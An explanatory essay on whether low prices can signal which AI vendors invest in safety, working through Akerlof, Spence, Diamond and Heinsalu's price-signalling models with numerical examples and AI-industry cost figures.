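# Can low prices reveal which AI vendors are careful about safety?

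## What it means for a price to reveal safety

Companies that buy AI services can test how well a service performs, but they usually cannot see how safe it is. For example, an insurer that wants a language model to read claims and draft replies to customers might try two services on a few hundred old claims and find no difference in their work. One vendor charges $3 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other charges $4. The insurer cannot tell from the trial which system is more likely to pass one customer's medical details to another, or to obey instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a document.

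The $3 price could be a warning that the vendor has skimped on safety, a reassurance that it has not, or no evidence either way. Which it is depends on whether a careful or a careless vendor has the lower cost per request, including the compensation and fines each expects to pay. If the careful vendor's cost is lower, it can charge a price that a careless rival could not sustain, so a low price is reassuring. If care makes each request more expensive to serve, a low price is either a warning or uninformative.

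In this section, a careful vendor is one that sells the safer product, and a careless vendor is one that sells the less safe product. Each vendor knows which it is, but buyers don't. *Price competition with uncertain quality and cost* (Heinsalu, 2019) models two competing firms in this situation. If better quality costs more to produce, the better firm charges at least as much as the worse one. If better quality costs less to produce, as Heinsalu suggests it does among mutual funds, the better firm charges less, but only because buyers can't see quality. If they could, the better firm would charge more.

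### Hidden quality and the market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of what goes wrong when only the seller knows the quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's economics prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

In Akerlof's used-car example, owners know whether their cars are sound or "lemons" but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each point of quality is worth $1,000 to an owner and $1,500 to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners whose cars score below 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5, which is worth $750 to buyers, so nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price, buyers value the average car on offer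 at no more than three-quarters of that price. No cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

What a price reveals depends heavily on what buyers believe. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) describes a case in which buyers' pessimism sustains itself. Buyers assume that only sellers with bad news about their goods are willing to sell, so sellers with good news cannot get a price they would accept. Those sellers then stay out of the market, which confirms the buyers' assumption.

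Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* that AI services fit the description rather well. A system can look highly accurate and still have hidden defects. Its provider has reason to publish flattering results and withhold unflattering ones. Users often cannot check its quality before or even after they use it, whereas the buyer of a bad car finds out by driving it.

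That delay weakens brand names, which Akerlof listed with guarantees and licences as institutions that counter the lemons problem. Brand names work partly because a disappointed customer can stop buying. *A Primer on Signaling* (Perri, 2015) calculates the lowest price at which this threat keeps a firm honest. In its example, a firm can make a good item for $2 or a shoddy one for $1, and buyers discover the difference after one period and tell everyone else. At a price of $2, an honest firm earns nothing, while a firm that cheats earns $1 once. Honesty is as profitable as cheating only when the price reaches $2 plus the interest rate, or $2.05 at 5 per cent, so buyers have reason to suspect a firm that charges less. By the same arithmetic, the price has to reach about $2.63 if a defect takes ten periods to surface, and no price is high enough if it never does.

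Akerlof's used-car market unravels because owners of good cars want more for them than owners of bad cars do, so a falling price drives out the good cars first. But if a careful AI vendor can serve a request for less than a careless one can, a falling price makes the careless vendor unprofitable first.

### Signals that only one kind of seller can afford

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses "signal" to mean an observable characteristic that a person can choose to change. In its example, the sellers are job applicants and their signal is education. One group of applicants is worth 1 to an employer, and a more able group is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less able group 1, in money and effort, and the more able group one-half. Education does not make either group more productive.

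Now suppose employers believe that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is abler, and pay them 2 instead of 1. An abler applicant who gets the 1.5 units ends up with 2 minus 0.75, or 1.25, which is more than the 1 on offer without it. A weaker applicant would end up with only 0.5, and so doesn't get the education. The employers hire, watch people work, and find that they were right. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because it is stable and the two kinds of applicant reveal themselves by choosing differently. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would also work, so what a signal means depends partly on what buyers happen to believe.

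In a pooling equilibrium both kinds do the same thing, so buyers learn nothing. In another of Perri's examples, a good worker is worth 20, a bad one is worth 6, and a quarter of workers are good. An employer who cannot tell them apart pays the average, 9.5. Bad workers will not copy a signal that costs them more than 14, the amount they would gain by passing as good. Good workers will signal only if it costs them less than 10.5, their gain over the average wage. If the signal costs bad workers 16 and good workers 12, nobody signals and everybody is paid 9.5.

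Neither example could produce separation if the signal cost both kinds the same. Any amount of education worth acquiring for one group would be worth acquiring for the other, so everyone would choose the same amount and employers could infer nothing from it. A vendor's statement that its system is safe carries little information for the same reason, since publishing it costs a careless vendor no more than it costs a careful one. Spence wrote that where people have little incentive to report truthfully, one has to look for other means by which information passes. A safety claim can become a signal if false claims carry a cost, for example if courts award damages for misrepresentation, because a careless vendor then expects to pay more for making the claim than a careful one does.

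A price can be a signal because charging it may reduce a seller's profit by an amount that depends on what the seller spends to serve a customer. Suppose the careful vendor spends $1.50 per million tokens and the careless vendor spends $2.20. At a price of $2 per million tokens, the careful vendor makes 50 cents and the careless vendor loses 20 cents, so a buyer who sees that price can reasonably conclude that the vendor is careful.

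High prices can also reveal which vendors are careful when care is expensive. Suppose a careful vendor spends $3 per million tokens and a careless one spends $1. Each customer buys a million tokens, and raising the price from $4 to $5 drives away 30 of every 100 customers. The careful vendor's profit would rise from $100 to $140, while the careless vendor's would fall from $300 to $280. The careful vendor loses less when customers leave because it was making only $1 on each of them, while the careless vendor was making $3.

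### Price competition and the cost of one more request

How far prices fall depends on competition. In the simplest account, which goes back to Joseph Bertrand in 1883, two firms sell the same thing and buyers choose whichever is cheaper. If each firm spends $2 to supply a unit and one charges $3, the other can charge $2.99 and take every customer. The first firm then has reason to charge $2.98, and the undercutting stops only at $2, because any lower price would lose money on every sale. In Heinsalu's benchmark, too, identical firms charge exactly what a unit costs them when buyers know their quality. If one firm could supply a unit for $1.50 while the other still spent $2, it would only need to charge slightly less than $2 to keep the whole market.

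This floor is the vendor's unit cost, or marginal cost, which is what it spends to serve one more unit, such as a million tokens. Fixed costs, such as training a model or evaluating it before release, stay the same however much the vendor sells. Suppose a vendor spends $10 million on tests before release, then sells 10 million units that each cost $2 to serve. The tests average $1 a unit, which the vendor has to earn back over the model's life to avoid a loss. But selling a unit at $2.50 still leaves it 50 cents better off than not selling it, so the tests don't stop it from cutting its price towards $2 in a price war. By contrast, a safety filter that runs on every request and adds 20 cents of computing per unit raises the floor to $2.20. A low price is therefore weak evidence that a vendor has skipped its evaluations, and somewhat better evidence that it runs few checks on each request.

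Fixed costs are large in this industry. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, though it calls these figures somewhat speculative. The ratio of research to serving costs is higher at two Chinese developers that published accounts when they listed their shares. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $38 million on serving in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $9 million on serving in the first half.

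More recent figures come from Anthropic's share prospectus. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company spent $2.4 billion serving tokens in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The $2.4 billion was a little over a quarter of the total computing and infrastructure expense, $8.945 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The 15-cent figure is an average across many models and customers, but it suggests that Anthropic's prices were well above the floor.

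The floor also depends on the time horizon. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing and owes much of it regardless of demand. Serving one more request costs a vendor almost nothing extra when its rented chips are idle, but when they are busy, it costs whatever the displaced request would have earned.

A vendor whose product does harm may also have to pay compensation, fines or higher insurance premiums. Its full unit cost is its unit cost plus what it expects to pay for these per unit sold. A low price can signal that a vendor is careful only if the careful vendor has a lower full unit cost than the careless one.

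### Whose safety

For a buyer such as the insurer, safety first means avoiding harm to itself. The system might delete the insurer's records or expose them to a thief. The insurer would bear that loss, so it will pay something to avoid it.

Other harm falls on third parties, such as a claimant whose valid claim the system rejects or a stranger defrauded with the service's help. The insurer cares about these people as far as the law, its reputation or its conscience makes it. A third kind of harm is very large in scale, such as that from an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its developers can no longer control. The damage could exceed anything a vendor could pay, and one buyer's choice of vendor hardly changes the risk.

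The distinction between harm to the buyer and wider harms matters because a careful vendor has reason to prove itself only if buyers who recognise its care are then more willing to buy. That is most plausible when the harm would fall on the buyers themselves. A low price could still be informative about wider harms if vendors that protect their customers' data also tend to guard against weapons misuse, but a vendor can be good at one and negligent in the other. Catastrophic losses also count only partly towards a vendor's full unit cost, because a bankrupt company pays only what it has.

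### Two races to the bottom

People use the phrase "race to the bottom" for two processes. In a race to the bottom in prices, vendors undercut one another until prices approach the careless vendor's unit cost. *Competitive pricing despite search costs if lower price signals quality* (Heinsalu, 2018) uses the phrase in this sense, for a model in which better firms prove their quality by charging less and worse firms have to cut their prices too. In a race to the bottom in standards, vendors cut back safety work because they fear losing sales or time to one another.

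Price cuts and cuts to safety work can happen independently. Two vendors may halve their prices in a year while keeping their safety staff and testing schedules. A vendor may also cut its testing from two months to two weeks, to release a model before a rival does, without changing its prices.

The pressure on standards often has little to do with price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will not take further steps to pace the development of the most advanced models unless the whole industry does. He also reads it as meaning that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get AI systems to improve their successors. Companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave under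 pressure. But the fear it describes is of falling behind in capability, and a vendor could have that fear even if prices never changed. In Heinsalu's model, by contrast, chance determines each firm's quality before any firm sets a price, so undercutting lowers prices without changing quality.

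## The model in which better firms charge less

The economist Sander Heinsalu has modeled two versions of the low-price signal. In his 2018 model, a buyer sees one vendor's price and has to spend time or money to learn the other's, whereas in his 2019 model buyers see both prices for free. The careful vendor charges less than the careless one in both models, by one cent in the first and often by more than a dollar in the second.

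### The market with costly search

Heinsalu's 2018 model has two vendors and a large number of buyers, who act in this order:

1. Chance makes each vendor careful or careless. Each vendor learns its own kind but not its rival's. Half the buyers start at one vendor and half at the other.
2. The vendors set their prices at the same time.
3. Each buyer sees the price of the vendor it starts with. It can buy, give up, or pay a search cost to see the other vendor's price.
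4. A buyer that has paid to look chooses between the two vendors or gives up.

The careful vendor has the lower unit cost, which in this model can be a full unit cost. Buyers cannot see quality, but all of them would pay more for the careful product if they could recognise it. Those who value the service most would pay the largest premium. Some buyers would not buy at a price equal to the careless vendor's unit cost.

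For example, suppose there are 1,000 buyers, 500 starting at each vendor, and each wants at most one unit, say a million tokens. The careless product is worth v dollars to a buyer, where v is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the careful product is worth 1.5v. A unit costs the careless vendor $3 more to serve than the careful one. All these amounts are measured from the careful vendor's unit cost, so its own cost counts as zero and its profit on a sale equals the price. If its actual cost is $1 a unit, a price of $3.00 in the example means an invoice for $4.00. Each vendor has an even chance of being careful, checking the second vendor's price costs a buyer 10 cents, and vendors charge in whole cents.

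In the outcome that Heinsalu's theorem picks out, a careful vendor charges $3.00 and a careless one charges $3.01.

### The Diamond paradox

Those prices are surprisingly low, because even a small search cost usually lets sellers charge high prices. Diamond (1971), in *A Model of Price Adjustment*, complained that most work on how prices adjust set out to find a process that would end at the competitive price. The process he modelled ended at the monopoly price however many firms were competing, a result economists call the Diamond paradox. In the standard set-up, which Ellison (2022) describes in *Consumer Search*, firms make an identical product at the same unit cost and choose their prices simultaneously.

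Suppose everyone knew that both vendors in the example were careless, so that a buyer had nothing to infer from a price. If checking the other vendor's price were free, the two would undercut each other to $3.00. But if checking costs 10 cents and buyers expect $3.00 everywhere, one vendor can charge $3.09 without losing customers to its rival, because nobody will spend 10 cents to save 9. The rival can do the same. Buyers then come to expect $3.09, which lets a vendor charge $3.18, and prices keep rising this way until they reach $6.50, the price a monopolist would choose. A vendor doesn't gain by cutting its price either, because the customers who start at its rival never see the cut. If checking cost 2 cents, prices would rise in smaller steps but still reach $6.50.

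Other economists have avoided the paradox by assuming that some buyers can search for free, see several prices in advertisements, have strong personal tastes or buy from the same firms repeatedly. Heinsalu's model needs none of these assumptions. Its buyers have reason to look at a second price because the vendor charging it may be better.

### The careful vendor cuts its price to be recognised

Heinsalu's proof begins by showing that a careful vendor never charges more than a careless one in any stable outcome in which both make sales. Write P_G and D_G for the careful vendor's price and expected sales, and P_B and D_B for the careless vendor's. Neither kind can gain by copying the other, so in the example:

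P_G × D_G ≥ P_B × D_B

(P_B − 3) × D_B ≥ (P_G − 3) × D_G

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves D_G ≥ D_B, so the careful vendor sells at least as much as the careless one. If the careless vendor would also earn more per sale at the careful vendor's price, it would copy that price. So P_B ≥ P_G.

This still allows both kinds to charge the same price, and they will do so if buyers are suspicious enough. Suppose both charge $4.00, and buyers take any other price as a sign that the vendor is careless. At $4.00 a buyer has an even chance of getting the careful product, so the purchase is worth 1.25v on average, and 340 of each vendor's 500 buyers accept. A careful vendor earns $1,360, and a careless one, which makes $1 a unit, earns $340. If a careful vendor cut its price, buyers would think it careless and it would earn less than half as much. So neither kind changes its price, and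 buyers can't tell from the price which vendors are careful.

The buyers' suspicion is hard to justify, though. If a vendor cuts its price to $3.90 and buyers believe it is careful, the product is worth buying for anyone with 1.5v above $3.90, which is 370 of its 500 buyers. A careful vendor would then earn $1,443 instead of $1,360. A careless vendor would make 90 cents on each sale and earn $333 instead of $340. Since a careless vendor would earn less by making the cut even if it convinced everyone, and a careful vendor would earn more, a buyer who sees $3.90 should conclude that the vendor is careful.

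That rule is the Intuitive Criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. Under this rule, if only one kind of seller could gain from an unexpected action, buyers should attribute the action to that kind. Once buyers reason this way, the careful vendor cuts its price to $3.90, and the vendors no longer share the $4.00 price. Heinsalu proves that the same reasoning rules out every shared price, as long as vendors can change their prices in small enough steps.

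Much of the argument depends on the criterion. Without it, the $4.00 outcome is stable, because each vendor is doing the best it can given what buyers believe, and nothing happens to prove the buyers wrong. The criterion is also hard for buyers to apply, because they have to work out what each kind of vendor would earn at a price they did not expect to see.

The price cut wins sales because 30 buyers who would not pay $4.00 for a 50% chance of getting the careful product will pay $3.90 when they are sure of getting it. If all 500 buyers had been willing to buy at $4.00, being recognised as careful would have brought the vendor no extra sales from them, and it would have had no reason to cut its price.

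### The careless vendor cuts its price to keep its customers

Because careful vendors now charge less, buyers who see a price of $4.00 know that the vendor is careless and have a reason to buy from another one.

Suppose a buyer values the careless product at $6 and the careful one at $9. Buying the careless product at once for $4.00 leaves the buyer $2.00 better off. If the buyer instead pays 10 cents to search, there is an even chance of finding a careful vendor at $3.90, for a gain of $5.10. Otherwise the buyer finds another careless vendor at $4.00, for a gain of $2.00. Searching therefore yields an average gain of $3.45 after the search cost. Every buyer willing to pay $4.00 for the careless product also does better by searching, so all of them search before they buy.

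If the rival is careful, all of a careless vendor's customers leave. A careless vendor therefore makes sales only when its rival is careless too, and by then every customer has seen both prices. The search cost no longer protects either vendor from price competition, so the two undercut each other as firms do in Bertrand's model.

The careless vendors' cuts then force the careful vendor to cut again. A price of $3.90 identified the careful vendor only because a careless vendor was earning $340 at $4.00 and would have earned $333 by copying. Once undercutting has reduced that $340 to a few dollars, a careless vendor would copy the $3.90 to earn $333. The careful vendor then has to cut to a price that is not worth copying. The careless vendors undercut one another again, which makes that price worth copying too, and these alternating cuts are the race to the bottom in prices.

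### Where the cutting stops

A careless vendor loses money on every sale below $3.00 and makes nothing at $3.00, so it cuts its price no lower than $3.01. The last cut, from $3.02 to $3.01, raises its profit by only one cent. If two careless vendors both charge $3.02, each sells to 349 of its own customers and earns $6.98. If one of them cuts its price to $3.01, it sells to 699 buyers and earns $6.99.

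The careful vendor could charge much less than $3.00, since the model sets its unit cost at zero, but Diamond's reasoning now lets it charge more. Suppose buyers expected careful vendors to charge $2.50. A careful vendor could charge $2.59 and none of its customers would look at its rival, because the extra 9 cents is less than the cost of looking. Buyers would still know it was careful, because a careless vendor would make a loss at that price. Careful vendors therefore raise their prices to $3.00 and stop there, because at $3.01 buyers would take them for careless.

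The careful vendor's expected profit is highest at $3.00. At that price it sells to 400 of the 500 buyers who start with it, and none of them looks further. If its rival is careless, it also wins 393 of the rival's buyers, who think an even chance of finding the careful product at $3.00 is worth the 10 cents it costs to look. Its expected profit is about $1,790. At $2.90 its expected profit would fall to about $1,740, because it would gain only about three more customers. The rival's buyers cannot know about the cut when they decide whether to look. At $3.01 all its buyers would look elsewhere, and it would keep them only if its rival were careless. Its expected profit would then be about $526.

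A careless vendor expects to earn $1.75. It has an even chance of meeting a careful rival, in which case it sells nothing. Otherwise it sells 349 or 350 units at a profit of one cent each.

So price-cutting ruins the careless vendor's profit but leaves the careful vendor earning $3 on every sale. The careful vendor gives up some profit to prove that it is careful, since a monopolist that buyers knew to be careful would charge $7.50. But it never has to sell below its own cost, or even close to it.

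Adding more vendors would leave these prices unchanged, because careless vendors already charge as little as they can and buyers who start at a careful vendor never look further. Prices would spread out if there were more grades of quality. If each better grade also has a lower unit cost, vendors in the worst grade charge one cent more than their own unit cost, those in the best grade charge the second-best grade's unit cost, and the rest charge something in between.

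### Why the model uses whole cents

With whole-cent prices, the two kinds of vendor set prices one cent apart. If vendors could charge any amount, careless vendors would undercut each other to exactly $3.00. A careful vendor would then want the highest price below $3.00, but no such price exists, because $2.999 is better than $2.99 and $2.9999 is better still. As a result, no stable outcome would satisfy the Intuitive Criterion. Heinsalu shows that this problem arises whenever prices can vary continuously near the careless vendor's unit cost, even if they come in steps everywhere else. Whole-cent prices avoid it because $3.00 is the highest price below $3.01.

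The later version, *Competitive pricing despite search costs when lower price signals quality* (Heinsalu, 2020, *Economic Theory*), instead handles the problem by letting each vendor charge any price and attach a free statement about its own quality. Careful and careless vendors both charge exactly $3.00, and both tell the truth. Free claims normally carry little information, but a careless vendor makes no profit on a sale at $3.00, so it gains nothing by attracting customers with a false claim.

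That honesty depends on the careless vendor's profit being exactly zero. If each extra customer also brought it a cent's worth of useful data, and buyers did not know this, it would claim to be careful and buyers would believe it. If buyers did know, the benefit would count as a lower unit cost, and both kinds would charge $2.99. In either version, buyers identify a careful vendor by comparing its price with the careless vendor's unit cost, so they have to know that cost quite precisely.

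### When buyers see every price

In *Price competition with uncertain quality and cost*, Heinsalu assumes that every buyer sees both prices without any search cost. Careless vendors again compete down to their unit cost, and they can now settle at exactly $3.00. The careful vendor's position changes more, because any price cut it makes is now visible to a careful rival's customers. If two careful vendors both charged $2.50, either could take the whole market by cutting its price to $2.49.

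The undercutting does not continue to zero, because each careful vendor has an even chance of facing a careless rival at $3.00. It can always charge just under $3.00, a price at which 800 of the 1,000 buyers want the careful product. It sells to all 800 if its rival is careless and to none if its rival is careful and cheaper, so it expects to earn 0.5 × 800 × $3, or $1,200.

A lower price is worth charging only if it earns at least as much. At a price P, buyers want the careful product if 1.5v is at least P, which is true of a fraction 1 − P/15 of them. The lowest price a careful vendor will ever charge is the one that is certain to win all these buyers and still earns only $1,200, or $1.20 for each of the 1,000 buyers:

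P(1 − P/15) = 0.5 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.2

Multiplying out gives P² − 15P + 18 = 0. The smaller root is (15 − √153)/2, or about $1.32. Below that price, a careful vendor would do better to give up on beating a careful rival and charge just under $3.00.

The careful vendor picks its price at random between $1.32 and $3.00, because a careful rival that could predict the price would charge slightly less. It must earn the same $1,200 at every price in that range, or it would drop the less profitable ones, and this determines how often it charges each price.

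Let F(P) be the probability that a careful vendor charges P or less. A vendor charging P loses its customers only if its rival is careful and cheaper, which has probability 0.5 × F(P). Equal profits then require:

P(1 − P/15) × (1 − 0.5 × F(P)) = 1.2

F(P) = 2 − 2.4 / [P(1 − P/15)]

The formula gives 0 at $1.32 and 1 at $3.00, as it should. A careful vendor charges less than $1.82 half the time, less than $2.00 about 62 per cent of the time and less than $2.50 about 85 per cent of the time. Its average price is about $1.92.

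Buyers can still infer from any price below $3.00 that the vendor is careful, because a careless vendor would lose money at that price. The signal is also much easier to notice than in the costly-search model, since the average price gap between careful and careless vendors is $1.08 instead of one cent. But the lower prices reduce the careful vendor's expected profit to $1,200, compared with about $1,790 in the costly-search model.

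The Intuitive Criterion also rules out an outcome here in which both kinds of vendor charge $3.00. That outcome could last indefinitely if buyers took every other price as a sign of carelessness, because a careful vendor would earn $1,140 from its half of the market at $3.00 and at most $720 at any other price. But a careless vendor could never gain by charging $2.99, so buyers who see that price should infer that the vendor is careful. A careful vendor that charged $2.99 would then take the whole market.

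### One vendor, or quality that buyers can see

Prices fall this low only when quality is hidden and the vendor has a competitor. The table shows what each kind of vendor in the example would charge with and without these conditions.

| Market | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Two vendors, hidden quality, costly search | $3.00 | $3.01 |
| Two vendors, hidden quality, free prices | $1.32 to $3.00 | $3.00 |
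| One vendor, hidden quality | $4.80 | $6.50 |
| One vendor, visible quality | $7.50 | $6.50 |
| One vendor of each kind, visible quality, free prices | $4.50 | $3.00 |
| Two vendors, visible quality, costly search | at least $4.50 | at least $3.00 |

A careful monopolist whose quality is hidden still lowers its price to be recognised. A careless monopolist would charge $6.50, sell to 350 buyers and earn $1,225. The careful one needs a price at which a careless vendor would earn no more than $1,225, even if buyers believed that vendor was careful. About $4.80 is low enough, since 680 buyers would accept it and a careless vendor would make only $1.80 on each. The careful monopolist gives up a good deal by charging this, because it would charge $7.50 if buyers could see its quality. But the careless monopolist stays at $6.50, because it has no rival to lose customers to.

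Heinsalu credits Shieh (1993), *Incentives for Cost-Reducing Investment in a Signalling Model of Product Quality*, with earlier work on low-price signalling by a single firm. Shieh asked whether a firm would invest in lowering its costs when buyers could see neither the investment nor the product's quality. Such a firm has reason to hesitate, because buyers cannot tell whether a lower price comes from lower costs or lower quality. Shieh found that hidden quality could either weaken or strengthen the incentive to invest, depending on whether the firm signals quality with a high price or a low one. Heinsalu adds a competitor, which forces the careless vendor to cut its price too.

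When buyers can see quality, the careful vendor no longer has a reason to cut its price. Suppose buyers can check quality for free and the market has one vendor of each kind. The careless vendor charges $3.00, and the careful one can charge $4.50. At those prices, a buyer with v equal to 3 gains nothing from either product, and everyone who values the service more prefers the careful vendor's, so the careless vendor sells nothing.

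When search is costly and quality is visible, the careful vendor charges at least $4.50. Its price rises gradually as before, but can now exceed $3.00 because buyers can see that the vendor is careful whatever it charges.

Making quality visible can lower some prices. If buyers can check quality for free and see that both vendors are careful, the vendors compete until their prices fall to unit cost, which is zero in the example. If quality were hidden, each would charge at least $1.32, because a lower price would lose revenue on sales it would win anyway if its rival were careless. Averaged over the possible pairings of vendors, however, buyers in the example pay $3.00 when they can see quality and about $2.13 when they cannot. With other numbers, the average price can be lower when quality is visible.

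Hidden costs alone would not lead vendors to undercut each other either. *Competitive pricing despite search costs when lower price signals quality* (Heinsalu, 2019), a draft of the journal article, considers vendors whose products are equally good but whose unit costs differ. If buyers face search costs, the vendor with the lower unit cost charges its monopoly price, and the other charges slightly more or its own monopoly price, whichever is lower. Neither vendor cuts its price further because neither has higher quality to signal.

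When search is costly, buyers in Heinsalu's model are worse off if they can see quality. They already learn it from the price, and seeing it directly removes the pressure on firms to keep the price down. Some buyers then go without a product they would have bought at $3.00. The comparison takes the number of careful vendors as given, so it leaves out any that would become careful once buyers could see the difference.

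## Conditions the model needs and AI markets may lack

In Heinsalu's model, a careless vendor can't make money at a careful vendor's price, and a careful vendor has a reason to cut its price. Either condition could be missing in AI markets.

### Low costs without care

The model so far assumes that every careful vendor has a low unit cost and every careless vendor a high one. Heinsalu also considers a market with all four combinations of cost and quality. Buyers can't see quality, so what they will pay depends on the quality they expect at a given price. Two vendors with the same unit cost therefore earn the same profit at any price, even if only one is careful. A low-cost careless vendor can charge the same price as a low-cost careful one, and always wants to. Buyers can infer from a low price only that the vendor's unit cost is low.

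How useful a low price is as a sign of safety depends on how closely low cost and care go together. Suppose 50 of 100 vendors are careful and 50 have low costs. If 30 of the 50 low-cost vendors are careful, a low price should raise a buyer's estimate of the chance that a vendor is careful from 50 to 60 per cent. If only 25 are careful, a low price carries no information about safety. Heinsalu finds that in that case each vendor charges its monopoly price for a product of average quality.

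A weak signal can still set off a full price war. With the 60 per cent figure, a buyer in the earlier example values a low-cost vendor's service at 1.3v on average and a high-cost vendor's at 1.2v. Even the least keen customer of a high-cost vendor expects to gain about 13 cents by checking the other vendor, which is more than the 10 cents it costs to check, so prices still fall to $3.00 and $3.01. A price war of the kind Heinsalu describes could therefore break out among AI vendors and leave buyers knowing little more about safety than before.

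Heinsalu expects low cost and high quality to go together partly because good management leads to both. A firm keeps every dollar it saves on costs, but buyers don't pay for improvements they can't see. A well-run firm therefore cuts costs as far as it can before working on quality, while a badly run firm never gets to quality at all. Even a well-run AI vendor may not get to it if it can still find large savings every few months. Low costs can also come from cheap electricity, a smaller model or busier chips, none of which makes a system less likely to leak a customer's medical details.

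### When safety costs more per request

Whether a low or a high price signals care depends on which kind of vendor has the lower full unit cost. If care makes each request more expensive, a high price signals care. As Bagwell and Riordan argued in *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991), the sales lost to a high price hurt a low-cost, low-quality seller most.

Suppose a single vendor serves the same 1,000 buyers, and a careful vendor now spends $1 a unit more than a careless one. This time, measure prices from the careless vendor's unit cost. If buyers know that the vendor is careless, it charges $5.00, sells to 500 of them and earns $2,500. A careful vendor would charge $8.00 if buyers could see its quality. But a careless vendor that charged $8.00 and passed for careful would earn about $3,733, so $8.00 proves nothing. The careful vendor needs a price P at which copying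 would earn a careless vendor no more than $2,500:

1,000 × P(1 − P/15) = 2,500

Two prices solve this equation, about $3.17 and about $11.83. The careful vendor charges $11.83 because it would earn about $2,289 at that price and only about $1,711 at the lower one, where it would have to spend the extra $1 on 789 units instead of 211. The careful monopolist in the previous section also had two such prices, but it earned more at the lower one, $4.80, because its unit cost was lower than a careless vendor's.

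*Look How Little I'm Advertising!* (Bagwell and Overgaard, 2005) shows that a high-quality monopolist in this position behaves as if buyers could see its quality but its unit cost were higher. In the example, it behaves as if safety added $8.66 to its unit cost instead of $1. It also advertises less than it would if buyers could see its quality, because advertising brings in sales and the firm is showing that it can do without them.

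Competition doesn't restore the race to cut prices. In Heinsalu's 2019 model, a better firm with higher costs never undercuts a worse one, though the two may charge the same price. Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Imperfect Competition and Quality Signaling*, study competing firms whose products also differ in ways that are a matter of taste. They find that signalling through price softens competition, and that low-quality firms always charge more and earn more than they would if buyers could see quality. For some parameter values, a low-quality firm earns more the more its product harms buyers. In the low-price model, by contrast, hidden quality ruins the careless vendor's profit.

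The same review in Daughety and Reinganum describes a 1986 model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which high quality can cost either more or less to supply than low quality. Depending on costs and repeat sales, a high-quality monopolist in that model signals with a high price, a low price, or a combination of price and advertising. A buyer of AI services who doesn't know which quality costs more to supply therefore can't interpret the price. Watching the price over time may not help, because a steady decline is compatible with signalling by either a high or a low price. In Bagwell and Riordan's model, the high price that signals quality falls as more buyers learn how good the product is.

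### Harm that falls on other people

Buyers who don't bear the harm have less reason to check a second price. Suppose a careless service does an average of $2 of harm per unit, 25 cents of it to the buyer and the rest to strangers. A buyer who cares only about its own losses will pay up to 25 cents more for a careful service. An even chance of finding one is therefore worth 12.5 cents, enough to justify a search that costs 10 cents. If the buyer's share of the same $2 were 15 cents, that chance would be worth 7.5 cents and the buyer wouldn't search. The careless vendor could then raise its price somewhat without losing customers.

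If all the harm fell on strangers, buyers would value the two services equally. In the earlier example, with both services worth v and the careful vendor's unit cost still $3 lower, the careful vendor would charge its monopoly price of $5.00. The careless vendor could charge about $5.20, because looking elsewhere costs a buyer 10 cents and offers only an even chance of saving 20 cents. A regulator who knew which vendor had the lower cost could still tell them apart by their prices. But buyers would have no reason to favour the careful vendor for its safety, and the careless vendor would make a comfortable profit.

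Low prices reveal little about how carefully a vendor guards against dangers such as weapons misuse, because the harm falls mainly on people other than the buyer. Liability can include some of that harm in the vendor's full unit cost, but it does not change how much the buyer values safety.

### Customers who would buy anyway

A careful vendor has no reason to cut a shared price that every buyer already accepts. Heinsalu shows that such a price can survive even the Intuitive Criterion.

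Suppose even the least eager buyer would pay $8 for a service it knew to be careful and nothing for one it knew to be careless. If the two are equally likely, that buyer will pay up to $4, so both kinds of vendor charge $4.00 and each sells to all 500 of its buyers. Cutting the price to $3.90 would cost either kind $50 and win no new customers. If buyers took a price of $5.00 as a sign of care, either kind would gain $500 by charging it. Because both would gain, buyers can't infer anything from the higher price, and the price stays at $4.00.

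This depends on buyers not seeing the other vendor's price. If they saw both, a careful vendor could charge $2.99, which no careless vendor would match, and sell to all 1,000 buyers for $2,990 in total, instead of to 500 buyers for $2,000. The extra 500 buyers would come from its rival, since the total number of buyers in the market would not change.

AI vendors publish many of their prices, which favours the second case, but a company that changes vendors may also have to test the new system on its own documents and rewrite the software around it. In Heinsalu's main example, every potential buyer at a careless vendor looks elsewhere if looking costs less than about 76 cents a unit. Above that, some stay, and the careless vendor sometimes charges more than $3.01 to profit from them. If a company must spend $20,000 on tests before choosing, the tests cost 20 cents a unit for an order of 100,000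 units and $2 a unit for 10,000. The pressure on careless vendors would therefore come mainly from their largest customers.

A company that already uses an AI service may also send it more requests when the price falls, or trust it with more sensitive work once it believes the vendor is careful. Either response gives a careful vendor some reason to cut its price, even if no new customers enter the market.

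### Selling below cost

In the model, a careless vendor never sells at a loss, because it gains nothing from a sale except the price. A real vendor may also benefit later. The customer may come back and pay a higher price or supply data for training the vendor's next AI system, and investors may value the company partly by how many customers it has.

Write c_G for the careful vendor's full unit cost and f_G for the future value that each unit sold brings it, with c_B and f_B for the careless vendor. At a price P, a vendor gains P − c + f on each unit. The careful vendor can therefore go as low as c_G − f_G and the careless one as low as c_B − f_B. A price that only the careful vendor can afford exists if

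c_G − f_G < c_B − f_B

which is the same as

f_B − f_G < c_B − c_G

The careless vendor can match any price the careful one can afford once its extra future value per unit exceeds its extra unit cost.

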